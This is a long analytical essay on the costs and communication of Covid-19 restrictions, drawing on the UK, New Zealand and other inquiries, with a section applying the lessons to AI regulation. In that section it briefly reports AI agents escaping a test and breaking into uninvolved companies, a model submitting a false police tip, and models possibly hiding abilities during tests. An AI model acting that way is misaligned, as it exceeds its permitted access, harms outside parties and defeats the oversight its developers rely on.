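Sweden's scores support Schleicher's argument. Swedish 15-year-olds who took the 2025 test were about ten when the pandemic began, and their schools stayed open. Yet Sweden's scores fell by 18 points in maths and 21 in reading between 2022 and 2025, more than the OECD average. His argument is less convincing for the fall between 2018 and 2022, which was the largest on record in maths and coincided with the closures. Even for that fall, the OECD described the link between closures and lower scores as "not so direct", according to Fortune's *School children around the world saw an ‘unprecedented drop in performance’* (2023).

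American results look more like lasting damage to one group of children. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026) reports that nine-year-olds, most of whom started school after the closures, improved between 2022 and 2025. Thirteen-year-olds, who were about eight in 2020, have made no progress since 2023 and are still below their pre-pandemic level. But scores for that age group began to fall in 2012, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Test Data Shows US Students Are Still Behind Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2026). A reasonable estimate is that the average pupil in the countries studied lost a third of a school year of learning over the whole pandemic. Nobody knows how much of that loss came from closing schools, and most of the decline since 2022 probably has other causes.

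### Delayed treatment and care homes

Some people in Britain with life-threatening conditions did not seek help. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry suggested that the slogan "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" may have given the impression that "healthcare was closed", according to Newswav's *Covid-19 inquiry latest*. Overwhelmed hospitals were not the only cause of delayed treatment. New Zealand's hospitals saw far fewer Covid patients, but delays there still led to fewer childhood immunisations, less cancer screening and longer waits for surgery, as The Spinoff reported from the commission's first phase.

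More than 43,000 people in UK care homes died with Covid between March 2020 and July 2022. Governments also restricted family visits, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's October 2026 report on the care sector called the resulting harm "immense" (Marsden, 2026, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*). Hallett said that some people could not be with dying relatives and that many still feel a guilt "they do not deserve to carry" (quoted in Dementia Community, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)*). Families gave similar testimony in the Inquiry's *Every Story Matters*.

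Care-home residents had more to gain from protection than almost anyone, but many were isolated without being protected. Hallett found that homes lacked adequate protection when they most needed it. Banning visitors did not stop staff or patients discharged from hospital from bringing in the virus. For a resident with a year to live, four months without visitors was a third of the time that ministers were trying to save. A ban was easier to defend in March 2020, when homes had few tests and little protective equipment, than later, when a visitor could take a test at the door.

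### Auckland and the public accounts

New Zealand's commissioners found that one lockdown lasted longer than officials had advised. Aucklanders lived under restrictions for 107 days in late 2021, after the Delta variant arrived. Ashley Bloomfield, the director-general of health, recommended an end date, but ministers kept the lockdown going to allow more testing. Gabel puts the overrun at four days, while 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026) puts it at six.

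Even a six-day overrun is less than 6 per cent of the total, so the weeks before it matter more. By October the virus could no longer be eliminated, but the government's decisions on alert levels did not clearly reflect this, according to Hunt (2026), in *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government’s response slow, but balanced*. Officials had not worked on alternatives to elimination earlier in the year, so ministers had little ready to switch to.

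*COVID-19 Inquiry Released*, a statement from the current government published by Scoop, says a former minister has acknowledged that by the end of 2021 the health benefits of lockdowns did not "emphatically outweigh" the costs. The government has a political interest in stressing this, and the wording is compatible with a modest net benefit. Aucklanders were still getting vaccinated at the time, so keeping the lockdown longer had some value.

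The Treasury put the total cost of the pandemic at NZ$66 billion, or about NZ$13,000 for each New Zealander. The commission wants the country to reduce its debt so that it can afford to respond to the next shock. But according to RNZ, Health Minister Simeon Brown said the commission had found that about half of the NZ$60 billion response fund went on things unrelated to the pandemic. If so, much of the debt came from the government's spending choices during the emergency, and New Zealand could have locked down just as strictly without taking it on. Future taxpayers, including the children who missed school, will repay the debt in either case.

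Australia's inquiry estimated that delays in buying and distributing vaccines cost the economy A$31 billion, according to Reuters' *Fewer Australians will accept lockdowns in future pandemics, report says* (2024). That is about 120 times the A$252 million the government then promised for a permanent disease-control centre. The estimate is less certain than a figure from the public accounts because it depends on how quickly the country would have reopened with earlier vaccines. It also suggests that part of the cost of restrictions came from a failure of procurement, since people lived under them for longer while they waited for vaccines.

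### What the orders themselves cost

Critics of lockdowns often count every loss after March 2020 as a cost of lockdown, while defenders often attribute the same losses to the virus. Both are adding up a total with three parts:

total cost = harm from the disease + cost of voluntary caution + extra cost of the orders

If sales fell in line with the customer visits that Goolsbee and Syverson tracked, the orders would account for only about $7 million of a $60 million loss on an American high street. This supports defenders' claim that the orders did little economic damage, but it weakens the case that they worked, because orders that barely changed behaviour cannot have prevented many infections. Critics who argue that the same orders devastated business and did nothing to the virus have to explain how the orders could change behaviour so much without slowing infections. A badly designed rule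 could do both, for example by closing places where few people caught the disease, but critics would have to show that the rule was like that.

Government orders account for a larger share of the lost schooling and lost care home visits than of the lost trade, because frightened customers could avoid restaurants even when they were open, while closed schools kept out even the children whose parents were willing to send them. The effect of orders on delayed treatment is harder to separate from other causes, since hospitals cancelled appointments, patients stayed away out of fear, and the virus made staff ill.

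### The people who decided and the people who paid

Macedo and Lee's criticism of the "laptop class" is partly about who made the decisions. Ministers, scientists and journalists could mostly work from home and keep their salaries, while warehouse workers and carers could not. Decision-makers who experience little of a policy's harm may underestimate it without any ill will.

The best counterargument is that poorer people also had the most to gain from less infection. In spring 2020, the Covid death rate in England's most deprived areas was more than twice the rate in the least deprived, according to the Office for National Statistics. With death rates of 130 and 60 per 100,000, a policy that cuts deaths by 20 per cent everywhere saves 26 people per 100,000 in poor areas and 12 in rich ones.

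But lockdown probably did not protect everyone equally. If it cut deaths by 30 per cent in rich areas, where most people could stay at home, and by 10 per cent in poor areas, where most could not, it would save 18 people per 100,000 in the rich areas and 13 in the poor ones. The reply therefore depends on how well the policy protected people who had to go to work, through sick pay, ventilation or masks. These numbers also leave out the burdens of lockdown, on which Macedo and Lee have the stronger evidence.

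Even there, the later evidence is mixed. IBTimes UK reported that US school districts in the highest income bracket were nearly four times as likely as the poorest to have returned to pre-pandemic levels by spring 2024. But across OECD countries, the gap between rich and poor pupils narrowed between 2022 and 2025, because reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged pupils and by only 4 among disadvantaged pupils. One would not expect the gap to narrow in this way if school closures had set poor pupils on a steadily worsening path.

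### One school closure in numbers

A hypothetical country of 10 million people closes its schools to 1.5 million pupils for eight weeks, about a fifth of a school year. Based on the Asian Development Bank review's figures, each pupil would lose about 0.2 years of learning at first, falling to about 0.1 after some recovery. If lifetime earnings are worth £400,000 today and a year of learning raises them by 5 per cent, that year is worth £20,000.

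cost = pupils × learning lost × value of a year's learning

benefit = deaths prevented × years of life gained each × value of a year of life

The values below are illustrative, and the last column shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay in the middle.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Can it flip the answer alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning lost per pupil, in school years | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
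| Value of a year's learning | £10,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 | No |
| Deaths prevented | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | Yes, above 6,250 |
| Years of life gained per death prevented | 5 | 8 | 12 | No |
| Value of a year of life | £30,000 | £60,000 | £100,000 | No |

With the middle values, the closure costs £3 billion and saves just under £1 billion. Neither doubling the value of a year of life nor halving the lost learning would make the closure worthwhile. The number of deaths prevented matters most because it is so uncertain. Estimates of how much school closures cut transmission differed more than fivefold between the first two waves, and waves also differed in size. The high figure of 20,000 deaths prevented is about a quarter of the deaths that Ferguson's forecast of an almost unrestricted epidemic would imply for a country of this size.

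Scaled up to England, the break-even point is about 35,000 deaths prevented by closing schools alone, compared with about 48,000 deaths there in the first wave. A late closure would be hard to defend on these numbers. An early closure against an unknown virus could break even if it helped to hold off a very large wave.

Smaller changes can also reverse the result when combined, for instance if both the learning lost and its value are at the low end. The calculation leaves out parents' lost work and children's loneliness on one side, and non-fatal illness and overcrowded hospitals on the other. It also subtracts losses to children from gains to people who are mostly old, which some would reject whatever the result.

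### What restricting AI would cost

An estimate of an AI rule's cost also has to exclude delays and losses that would have happened without the rule. If a law makes developers wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and a company already waits 14 days by choice, the law delays that company by 46 days. If customers abandon a product after a frightening incident, the lost sales are not a cost of the rule that follows.

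| Cost | Who would bear most of it |
|---|---|
| Later medical and scientific gains | Patients, including people who are not yet ill |
| Entrenched incumbents | New companies, and customers who pay higher prices |
| Ground lost to foreign rivals | Citizens of the country that restricts, and its allies |
| Accidents and misuse if nobody restricts | Anyone the system harms, including people in countries with no say |

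Restrictions on AI could lead to many deaths by delaying medical treatments. If AI would help researchers find a treatment that saves 12,000 lives a year, delaying that treatment by two months would mean 2,000 more deaths. But a two-month delay in training a model would not necessarily delay the treatment by two months, because clinical trials take years and scientists can keep using existing models in the meantime.

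Nobody could ever identify those 2,000 people. Researchers eventually found the lost schooling by comparing pupils' test results with those of earlier pupils, but a drug that was never invented has no earlier patients to compare with. Drug regulators have long faced the same imbalance. They hear from the victims when they approve a harmful medicine, but hardly ever from anyone harmed when they delay a good one, because nobody knows which patients it would have saved. Officials regulating AI would have the same incentive to overlook forgone benefits.

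AI's benefits have powerful advocates, which schoolchildren lacked in 2020. Developers have money, lobbyists and a commercial reason to promise cures. Politicians may therefore hear a lot about AI's general benefits and very little about which patients a particular rule would affect. They may also be too quick to choose rules whose harms are invisible. Doctors would complain the same day if a government switched off a tool their hospital relied on, but nobody can complain about losing a model that a company never trained.

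The effect on competition depends on how legislators write the rule. A $10 million safety evaluation is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million. Exempting less capable models would spare most small companies, though not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders. A company that slows down may lose very little ground if its rivals slow down too.

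Leaving AI unrestricted also lets some people put others at risk. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test in July 2026, they broke into companies that had no part in it. A developer that moves fast keeps the revenue, while outsiders carry much of the risk. Macedo and Lee make a similar complaint about the laptop class. But the complaint also applies to people who favour restrictions, because if restrictions delay a cure, a healthy official can wait for it much more comfortably than someone who is dying.

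Governments could reduce this problem by writing an impact statement before they restrict AI, as New Zealand's commissioners recommend for pandemic rules. Officials would ask hospitals, laboratories and smaller companies which projects the rule would stop, for how long, and whether an exemption could let them continue. A list of named projects would help a minister more than a general promise that AI will cure disease.

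## Expert advice and communication with the public

In 2020, ministers relied mainly on their advisers to learn about the effects of restrictions, and the public relied mainly on ministers. Baroness Hallett thinks British scientists generally gave good advice. But ministers often heard that advice without the scientists' doubts, and the public heard it as slogans.

### From scientists to ministers

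Officials had designed SAGE for short emergencies, but it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, drew up the first list of invitations, and Vallance later acknowledged a tendency to choose people already "known". Lucy Yardley, a psychologist who co-chaired the behavioural science subgroup, told Hallett that nobody had time to search more widely, so the work fell to people who could get away from their day jobs. Scotland's advisory group also grew out of existing networks, and it had no specialist in ethics or health economics.

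Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought the advice was less robust because researchers from two London institutions dominated the modelling group. This criticism is serious because estimates of lockdown's effect later varied so much between models. Whitty answered that a group that included every viewpoint would become "impossibly large" and leave less time for argument. Hallett recommends a permanent register of experts, filled through open calls, so the search for experts would not have to happen during an emergency.

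SAGE also did not know what ministers were trying to achieve. The modeller John Edmunds said his colleagues were slow to study lockdowns in early March because they could not tell whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers wanted to know when to act, but the scientists could not advise them without knowing what outcome they wanted.

The problem continued after the first lockdown, when the government aimed to keep the number of people each case infects below one. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group, called this "only half a strategy". If each case infects exactly one other person, new infections stay constant, whether at 1,000 a day or 10,000. At a fatality rate of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 infections a day lead to 5 deaths a day, and 10,000 lead to 50. Choosing between these levels was a political decision that ministers never clearly made.

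SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single consensus view, a practice that followed a 2010 review of the response to swine flu. Mark Woolhouse, the Edinburgh epidemiologist who had raised the alarm in January, complained that the minutes left out minority opinions and so steered ministers towards a narrow set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, replied that a prime minister who hears several conflicting opinions will ask the chief medical officer which one to believe, so one person's view decides the matter. Hallett mostly agrees with Van-Tam, but she wants the minutes to record how confident the group is and where the uncertainty comes from. In 2020 SAGE had a scale for expressing confidence but used it only occasionally.

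Some ministers struggled with the advice even when it was clear. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". A more damaging mistake was to treat scenarios as forecasts. A forecast estimates what will probably happen, while a scenario works out what would happen under stated assumptions, which may be deliberately pessimistic. In October 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown. When deaths did not match those scenarios, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers.

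Economics had no equivalent of SAGE. In September 2020 a briefing paper advised the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown. It called the likely economic effect "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising.

### "Following the science"

Ministers said they were following the science, or used similar words, at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Scientists could estimate how many infections closing the pubs would prevent, but whether the benefit justified closing them was a value judgement. Ministers who presented that judgement as a scientific finding made it hard to see who had decided. Hallett thinks this may have contributed to the abuse that scientists received.

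Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed, saying that the phrase did not put too much responsibility on scientists because politicians had considered the advice and then taken the decisions themselves. Arlene Foster, the first minister there, called the idea "something of a comfort blanket" for society. Frightened people do want to hear that decisions rest on evidence, but Swann was describing what happened inside government, which the public could not see. Johnson told the Inquiry that he had recognised the limits of the "mantra" by 28 February, but his government kept using it for weeks. One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), which strongly defends SAGE, also calls the phrase unhelpful because it blurs the difference between advising and deciding.

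The public could not check the science at first because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May 2020, more than four months after the first meeting. The delay reflected the usual practice of publishing minutes only after a crisis had ended. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, largely in response to the secrecy. Whitty thinks publication should be the default but worries that naming scientists may expose them to threats. The government never routinely published its economic advice, which added to the impression that science alone was driving policy.

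Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, did better on 23 April, when she told Scots that the science would "never be exact" and that ministers would have to make careful judgements. She was less careful in June, when she spoke of driving the virus towards "total elimination". She later said she had used the phrase colloquially to mean maximum suppression.

The current Labour government in the UK has accepted that its Conservative predecessors failed to turn scientific advice into coherent policy "in a transparent, methodical way". Accepting criticism of a rival party is politically easy, but the evidence supports this criticism.

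### Slogans, guidance and law

"Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" was an effective slogan. Polling suggested that 94 per cent of the public had seen and understood it. Lee Cain, Johnson's director of communications, developed it with an outside agency and wanted one simple instruction, repeated often.

The campaign barely mentioned the exceptions to the instruction, such as leaving home to get medical care or to escape violence. The government's campaign to tell victims of abuse that they could leave home began only on 11 April, almost three weeks into the lockdown. NHS England, which had no part in designing the slogan, began its own campaign on 25 April to persuade patients to come back. By then, the Inquiry found, the slogan had kept some seriously ill people away from hospital. The Treasury calculated that 56 per cent of construction workers were not working by May, although the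 rules allowed them to. Some sites had probably closed for other reasons, but Sunak thought the message had been "slightly lost".

Cain's defence was that too much detail would have weakened the main message. That is plausible for a poster, but it does not explain why the government waited weeks to start a second campaign for people who needed to go out.

People also had trouble telling advice from law. Johnson told the country to stay at home on 23 March, but the regulations took effect three days later. He also said people could exercise once a day. The Welsh regulations included that limit but the English ones did not, so a police officer who stopped someone in England for going on a second run was enforcing advice rather than law. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that such confusion undermined trust and compliance, and in some cases made enforcement practically impossible.

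Messages got worse as the rules grew more complicated. In May the government replaced "Stay Home" with "Stay Alert", which David Halpern, head of the Behavioural Insights Team, criticised for causing anxiety without telling anyone what to do. Scotland used the acronym FACTS for five precautions, but a later study found that 1 per cent of people could recall all five and 38 per cent could recall none. Japan asked people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, advice they could apply to situations that no rule covered. Hallett prefers this approach. It works better for advice than for law, because "crowded" is too vague a standard for a court to fine people fairly.

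A successful slogan can also be hard to change. SAGE agreed on 23 July 2020 that ventilation was important. Halpern and Dominic Cummings both say they pushed to add it to the government's main slogan, "Hands, Face, Space". Ministers did not add "Fresh Air" until 29 March 2021, after the deadly second winter.

### The American reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but that health workers needed them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, said on television that there was no reason to walk around with a mask. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings in public.

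Many people concluded that officials had told a "noble lie" about masks, a falsehood meant to serve the public good, because it was hard to see why masks would protect nurses but be useless to shoppers. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in *Covid a lesson for officials on fragility of trust*, recalls warning in March 2020 that officials seemed to be tailoring their message to the mask shortage and that this would backfire. Fauci gave the charge some support that June, when he said health officials had worried that medical staff would run short of masks.

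The usual defence of the change in mask advice is that the science changed. Blumenthal and Morone (2026), in *How COVID turned America against science*, point out that researchers first assumed Covid-19 behaved like influenza and then discovered that people without symptoms were spreading it. That discovery gave everyone a reason to wear a mask, since anyone might be infectious, and the CDC cited this reason in April 2020.

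Frances Lee, although a critic of the pandemic response, also doubts that Fauci was lying. In *Frances Lee & Stephen Macedo on Why Institutions Failed During COVID*, she told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Fauci's February advice matched the sceptical view of masks in the plans written before the pandemic. She added that a shortage doesn't explain the advice very well because cloth masks were never scarce. Her co-author, Stephen Macedo, said they don't really know what Fauci was thinking.

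Comparing officials' public and private statements is one way to test the charge. On 5 February, Fauci emailed a former health secretary that an ordinary drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping the virus out. His private advice matched his public advice, which suggests that he believed it. The shortage may still have affected how firmly he and Adams spoke.

The better criticism is that officials were too confident. There was little evidence that masks protected the public, but that was not evidence that they didn't. Even Parmet, who defends much of the American response in *Reflections and Revisionism*, counts the early statements discouraging masks as clear errors. Officials then became too confident that cloth masks worked, though even the large Bangladeshi trial produced an unclear result for them. In February, officials could have said that hospitals needed the available masks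 most and that nobody knew how much masks would help anyone else. Both statements were true, and officials would not have had to retract them in April.

### The six-foot rule

Americans also had to stay six feet apart. According to Tufekci, Fauci told congressional investigators that the rule "sort of just appeared" and that he was not aware of any studies supporting it. He later explained that he had meant no clinical trial had compared distances, and said that the CDC had set the rule.

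The six-foot rule had some basis in old research on how far droplets travel from the mouth, but risk falls gradually with distance, with no sudden drop at six feet. The World Health Organization recommended at least one metre, a little over half as far. Choosing a distance means deciding how much inconvenience to accept for a given reduction in risk, so this was another value choice, even though it looked like a measurement.

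The inconvenience was considerable because the floor space each person needs rises with the square of the distance:

people who fit ≈ usable floor area / distance²

A classroom with 720 square feet of usable floor fits 20 pupils spaced six feet apart, or 80 spaced three feet apart, so for many schools the required distance determined whether every child could attend on the same day. Polly van den Berg and colleagues compared Massachusetts school districts that required at least three feet with those that required at least six. They found similar infection rates among pupils, but the margin of error was wide, from about 40 per cent fewer infections in the three-foot districts to about a third more. In March 2021 the CDC reduced the distance to three feet in most classrooms where pupils wore masks.

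A larger problem was the assumption that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fell to the floor. In March 2020 the World Health Organization declared on social media that Covid-19 was "NOT airborne". If infectious particles hang in the air, staying six feet apart gives little protection in a stuffy room, while a beach is fairly safe. Tufekci blames this mistake for closed parks and for money spent on plastic barriers that could have bought air filters. This was a serious failure even if no one lied, and the defence that knowledge changed is weaker here than for masks, because scientists were pressing for recognition of airborne spread by July 2020 and official advice changed slowly.

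Macedo has a stronger example of deliberate misdirection. He told Mounk that in 2020 the World Health Organization changed its online definition of herd immunity to mention only vaccination, leaving out immunity from infection, and changed it back after critics noticed. He thinks the aim was to encourage people to wait for a vaccine. He considers that arguably the right advice, but objects that officials misled people in order to give it.

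### How scientists treated dissent

In October 2020, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford published the Great Barrington Declaration. They wanted people at low risk to resume normal life and build immunity through infection, while governments concentrated on protecting the vulnerable. Francis Collins, head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Fauci to ask for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal and called the three scientists "fringe".

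There were good scientific objections to the proposal. *Reflections and Revisionism* cites an estimate that over 176 million Americans, more than half the population, had a condition that put them at high risk. The declaration did not explain how to separate them from everyone else. The timing was also poor, because large vaccine trials were already under way. Parmet still finds the attempt by Collins and Fauci to quell the debate troubling. But she also argues that the declaration's authors, including Bhattacharya, who now runs the NIH, were hardly silenced, since it caused a huge public argument and most governors were already closer to its position than to that of its critics.

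On 20 September 2020 Johnson met several British dissenters, including Carl Heneghan, along with Anders Tegnell, who had led Sweden's response. Six weeks later he announced a second lockdown. Hallett cites the meeting as evidence that ministers sought alternative views. It also supports Van-Tam's worry, because a prime minister who found doubling times difficult was choosing between rival epidemiologists. A written exchange in which each side answered the other's best objections would have helped him more.

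The dissenters had a better case on the origin of the virus than officials admitted. In March 2020 Kristian Andersen, the virologist who later disputed Amodei's bioweapon examples, and four colleagues wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Andersen had thought a laboratory escape was likely in early February, according to messages that congressional investigators later released. He says new data on related viruses changed his mind, which is a respectable reason. But a month after publication he was still telling colleagues that he was not fully convinced that laboratory culture had played no part.

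On the origins of the virus, comparing public and private statements supports the critics' case. Tufekci writes that NIH officials were privately alarmed about safety at the Wuhan laboratory, and that one senior adviser deleted emails about the virus's origins to keep them from public view. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made. None of this shows that the virus came from a laboratory. An expert group at the World Health Organization said in 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spillover but could not exclude a leak, while the CIA leaned towards a leak with low confidence. The scientists could have said in 2020 that they thought a natural origin more likely but lacked the Chinese records needed to be sure.

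Macedo quotes a Stanford scientist who told the *Washington Post* in 2020 that debates about lockdowns were important but could "confuse people" if held in public. Researchers have tested this claim about how people react to candour.

### Experiments on candour

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments in 2020 with 5,780 participants. People read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and others read that it could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment took place on the BBC News website.

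Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the people who produced them fell only slightly. Vague verbal warnings caused most of the drop, while numerical ranges did little or no harm. An official who fears looking ignorant should therefore give a range, such as "between 5,000 and 10,000 infections", rather than say only that the figure is uncertain.

Most of these figures required nothing of the reader. In a 2021 paper, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested a harder case with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read different descriptions of a Covid vaccine. Some descriptions openly disclosed good features, others openly disclosed drawbacks, and the rest were vague and reassuring.

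Disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, so officials who fear candour are right that it can have an immediate downside. But disclosure also increased trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Both studies measured only what people said after reading one text, not how they responded over a year of changing advice. The results still weaken the case for the noble lie, whose defenders accept some dishonesty in exchange for better compliance. In Petersen's experiment, vagueness did not improve compliance. A health department could run the same kind of test on its own messages in a few days, before sending them to everyone.

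### AI experts who work for AI companies

In the Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI researchers have a limitation similar to that of public-health officials during Covid-19. The officials put safety first because their training taught them to, and Fauci said he was not an economist. AI researchers know how the systems work, but Cowen thinks social and political scientists should design the checks and balances for those systems.

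This is a good argument against letting AI researchers write the law alone, but a weaker reason to discount what they say about the danger, since a political scientist cannot tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. The two kinds of knowledge also depend on each other. A cap on computing power may be easy to enforce and still fail if developers can get the same results with less. SAGE's experience suggests consulting both groups and publishing both sets of advice, which Britain did not do with its economists.

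Expert advice on AI also faces conflicts of interest that SAGE mostly avoided. Many SAGE members were academics who were not paid for their advice. Many leading AI experts work for the companies that governments want to regulate, and often own shares in them, which gives them a reason to play down the risks of their products. Critics also accuse them of exaggerating future risks to make the technology look powerful or to bring in rules that hurt smaller rivals. People outside the companies who suspect both motives can dismiss almost anything an employee says.

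In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction within a decade. He also judged current models to be low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported that month in *AISN #81*. These statements can both be true. If the risk is 1 in 8,000 this year and doubles every year, the total over ten years is about 12 per cent, almost all of it in the last few years:

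total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₀)

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how easily a listener could go wrong by hearing only half of the message. In late February 2020 Fauci said that the risk to Americans was still low and that this could change. The warning that it could change turned out to matter much more. An expert who calls today's risk low should therefore say how long that judgement is likely to hold and what would change it.

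The two halves of Hubinger's statement also deserve different treatment. His employer, Anthropic, would gain little if the public believed its industry may kill everyone, although this is less clear if such warnings serve as hype. Anthropic does benefit if people think its current models are safe. This is not evidence that Hubinger is wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to check his judgement of current models first. That judgement is also easier to check because the models already exist.

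Excluding company experts would leave governments without much of the knowledge they need. SAGE separated participants, who debated the advice, from observers, who could only clarify points. An AI advisory group could use a similar division, with company staff presenting evidence and answering questions while people without a financial stake write the conclusions. The group would need to recruit those people in advance, since many academics who understand frontier models also have ties to the companies.

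Independent advisers still depend on companies to tell them what has happened. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October Anthropic described this and other unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company called the overall impact minimal, and the police system had marked the tip as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

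A company can be slow to detect an incident because its monitoring is poor, or slow to report one because its managers hesitate. Regulators need to know which it was, because better software would fix the first problem and a legal deadline would fix the second. They could require companies to publish the dates when each incident happened, when staff noticed it, and when they told the people affected.

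## How trust was lost and what follows from it

Trust in government, doctors and scientists can differ, though people often treat it as one thing when they argue about how the pandemic damaged it. A person can distrust the health minister, follow their own doctor's advice and have no firm view of scientists. Surveys that measure these kinds of trust separately have recorded changes that differed greatly in size and happened at different times.

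### Whom people stopped trusting

Trust in government often rises at the start of a crisis, which political scientists call the rally-around-the-flag effect. *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) tracks trust among 6,501 Germans interviewed both before and during the pandemic. On a four-point scale, their average trust in nine institutions, including the government, the courts, the police and the media, rose from 2.37 to 2.55 in the winter of 2020–21. A year later it was slightly below its pre-pandemic level. Trust in the main national political institutions was still higher than before the pandemic, but trust in the police and social media was lower. Anyone who measures the loss of trust from the 2020 peak will therefore mistake some of the rally's end for lasting damage.

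In the United States, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's polls on scientists. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues surveyed attitudes to doctors in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about people's own healthcare providers and about federal agencies such as the CDC. *Trust in CDC falls* (de Beaumont, 2026) also covers the CDC's advice.

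| What Americans said | Earlier | Latest | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 87%, April 2020 | 77%, October 2025 | Kennedy and Kikuchi: 5,111 adults, random sample |
| "A lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals | 71.5%, April 2020 | 40.1%, January 2024 | Perlis and colleagues: 443,455 online volunteers over 24 rounds |
| Confidence in their own healthcare provider | 88%, September 2024 | 87%, August 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 1,904 adults, random sample |
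| Confidence in the CDC | 72%, September 2024 | 61%, August 2026 | The same survey |
| Trust in the CDC's health recommendations | 77%, spring 2025 | 50%, spring 2026 | de Beaumont: 2,205 adults, random sample |

The figure that shows a steep fall in trust in doctors counts only people who chose the top answer. In 2023, 42 per cent of respondents trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" and another 47 per cent "some", which leaves 11 per cent with little or no trust. The series also starts near a peak, since a Gallup poll found that the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly rose from 65 to 77 per cent between 2019 and 2020. In August 2022 the researchers changed their question from whether doctors would handle the outbreak well to whether they would "do what is right". They later put both versions to 4,001 people and found a correlation of 0.76. People who gave high answers to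 one version therefore tended to give high answers to the other, but the two versions could still produce different percentages.

Trust in doctors probably fell, but it had stopped falling by 2023. The timing became a political issue in December 2025, when a reporter asked Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, about falling trust in his agency, and he cited the fall in trust in doctors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center replied that trust in the agencies had dropped in 2025, while trust in doctors was flat.

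Almost all of the fall in confidence in scientists was among Republicans. Their confidence fell from 85 per cent in April 2020 to 63 per cent in December 2021 and has hardly moved since, while Democrats have stayed near 90 per cent. Republicans and people who lean Republican are a little under half of American adults, so their 20-point fall to today's 65 per cent accounts for about 9 points of the 10-point national fall.

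Americans' trust in one another had fallen long before Covid. In the General Social Survey, the share who said most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. Pew also found 34 per cent in 2023–24.

### What trust does in an emergency

Trust lets people act on advice they have no time or ability to check. Contact tracers need honest answers from strangers, and a vaccination campaign needs people to accept a new product on the word of others. Perlis and colleagues found that unvaccinated people with a lot of trust in doctors had roughly two to four times the odds of getting vaccinated by the next survey. They reported their trust before they were vaccinated, so vaccination can't have caused it, but something else, such as a trusting family, may have caused both.

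The most widely cited evidence comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which compared infection rates in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for differences such as income, altitude and season. Official scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infections, but higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. If the relationship was causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent. Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 51 per cent.

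There are good reasons to doubt that the relationship was entirely causal. The researchers tested trust, inequality, corruption and 25 other factors one at a time, so the estimate for each factor also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it, just as estimates of the effect of lockdowns can include the effect of voluntary caution. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to be unequal and corrupt. If trusting countries had 30 per cent fewer infections, and 20 percentage points of that came from less crowded housing and better sick pay, a campaign to raise trust would achieve only a third of the reduction the comparison suggests. Some of the trust surveys also date from 2020 and 2021, when governments may have gained trust by keeping infections low.

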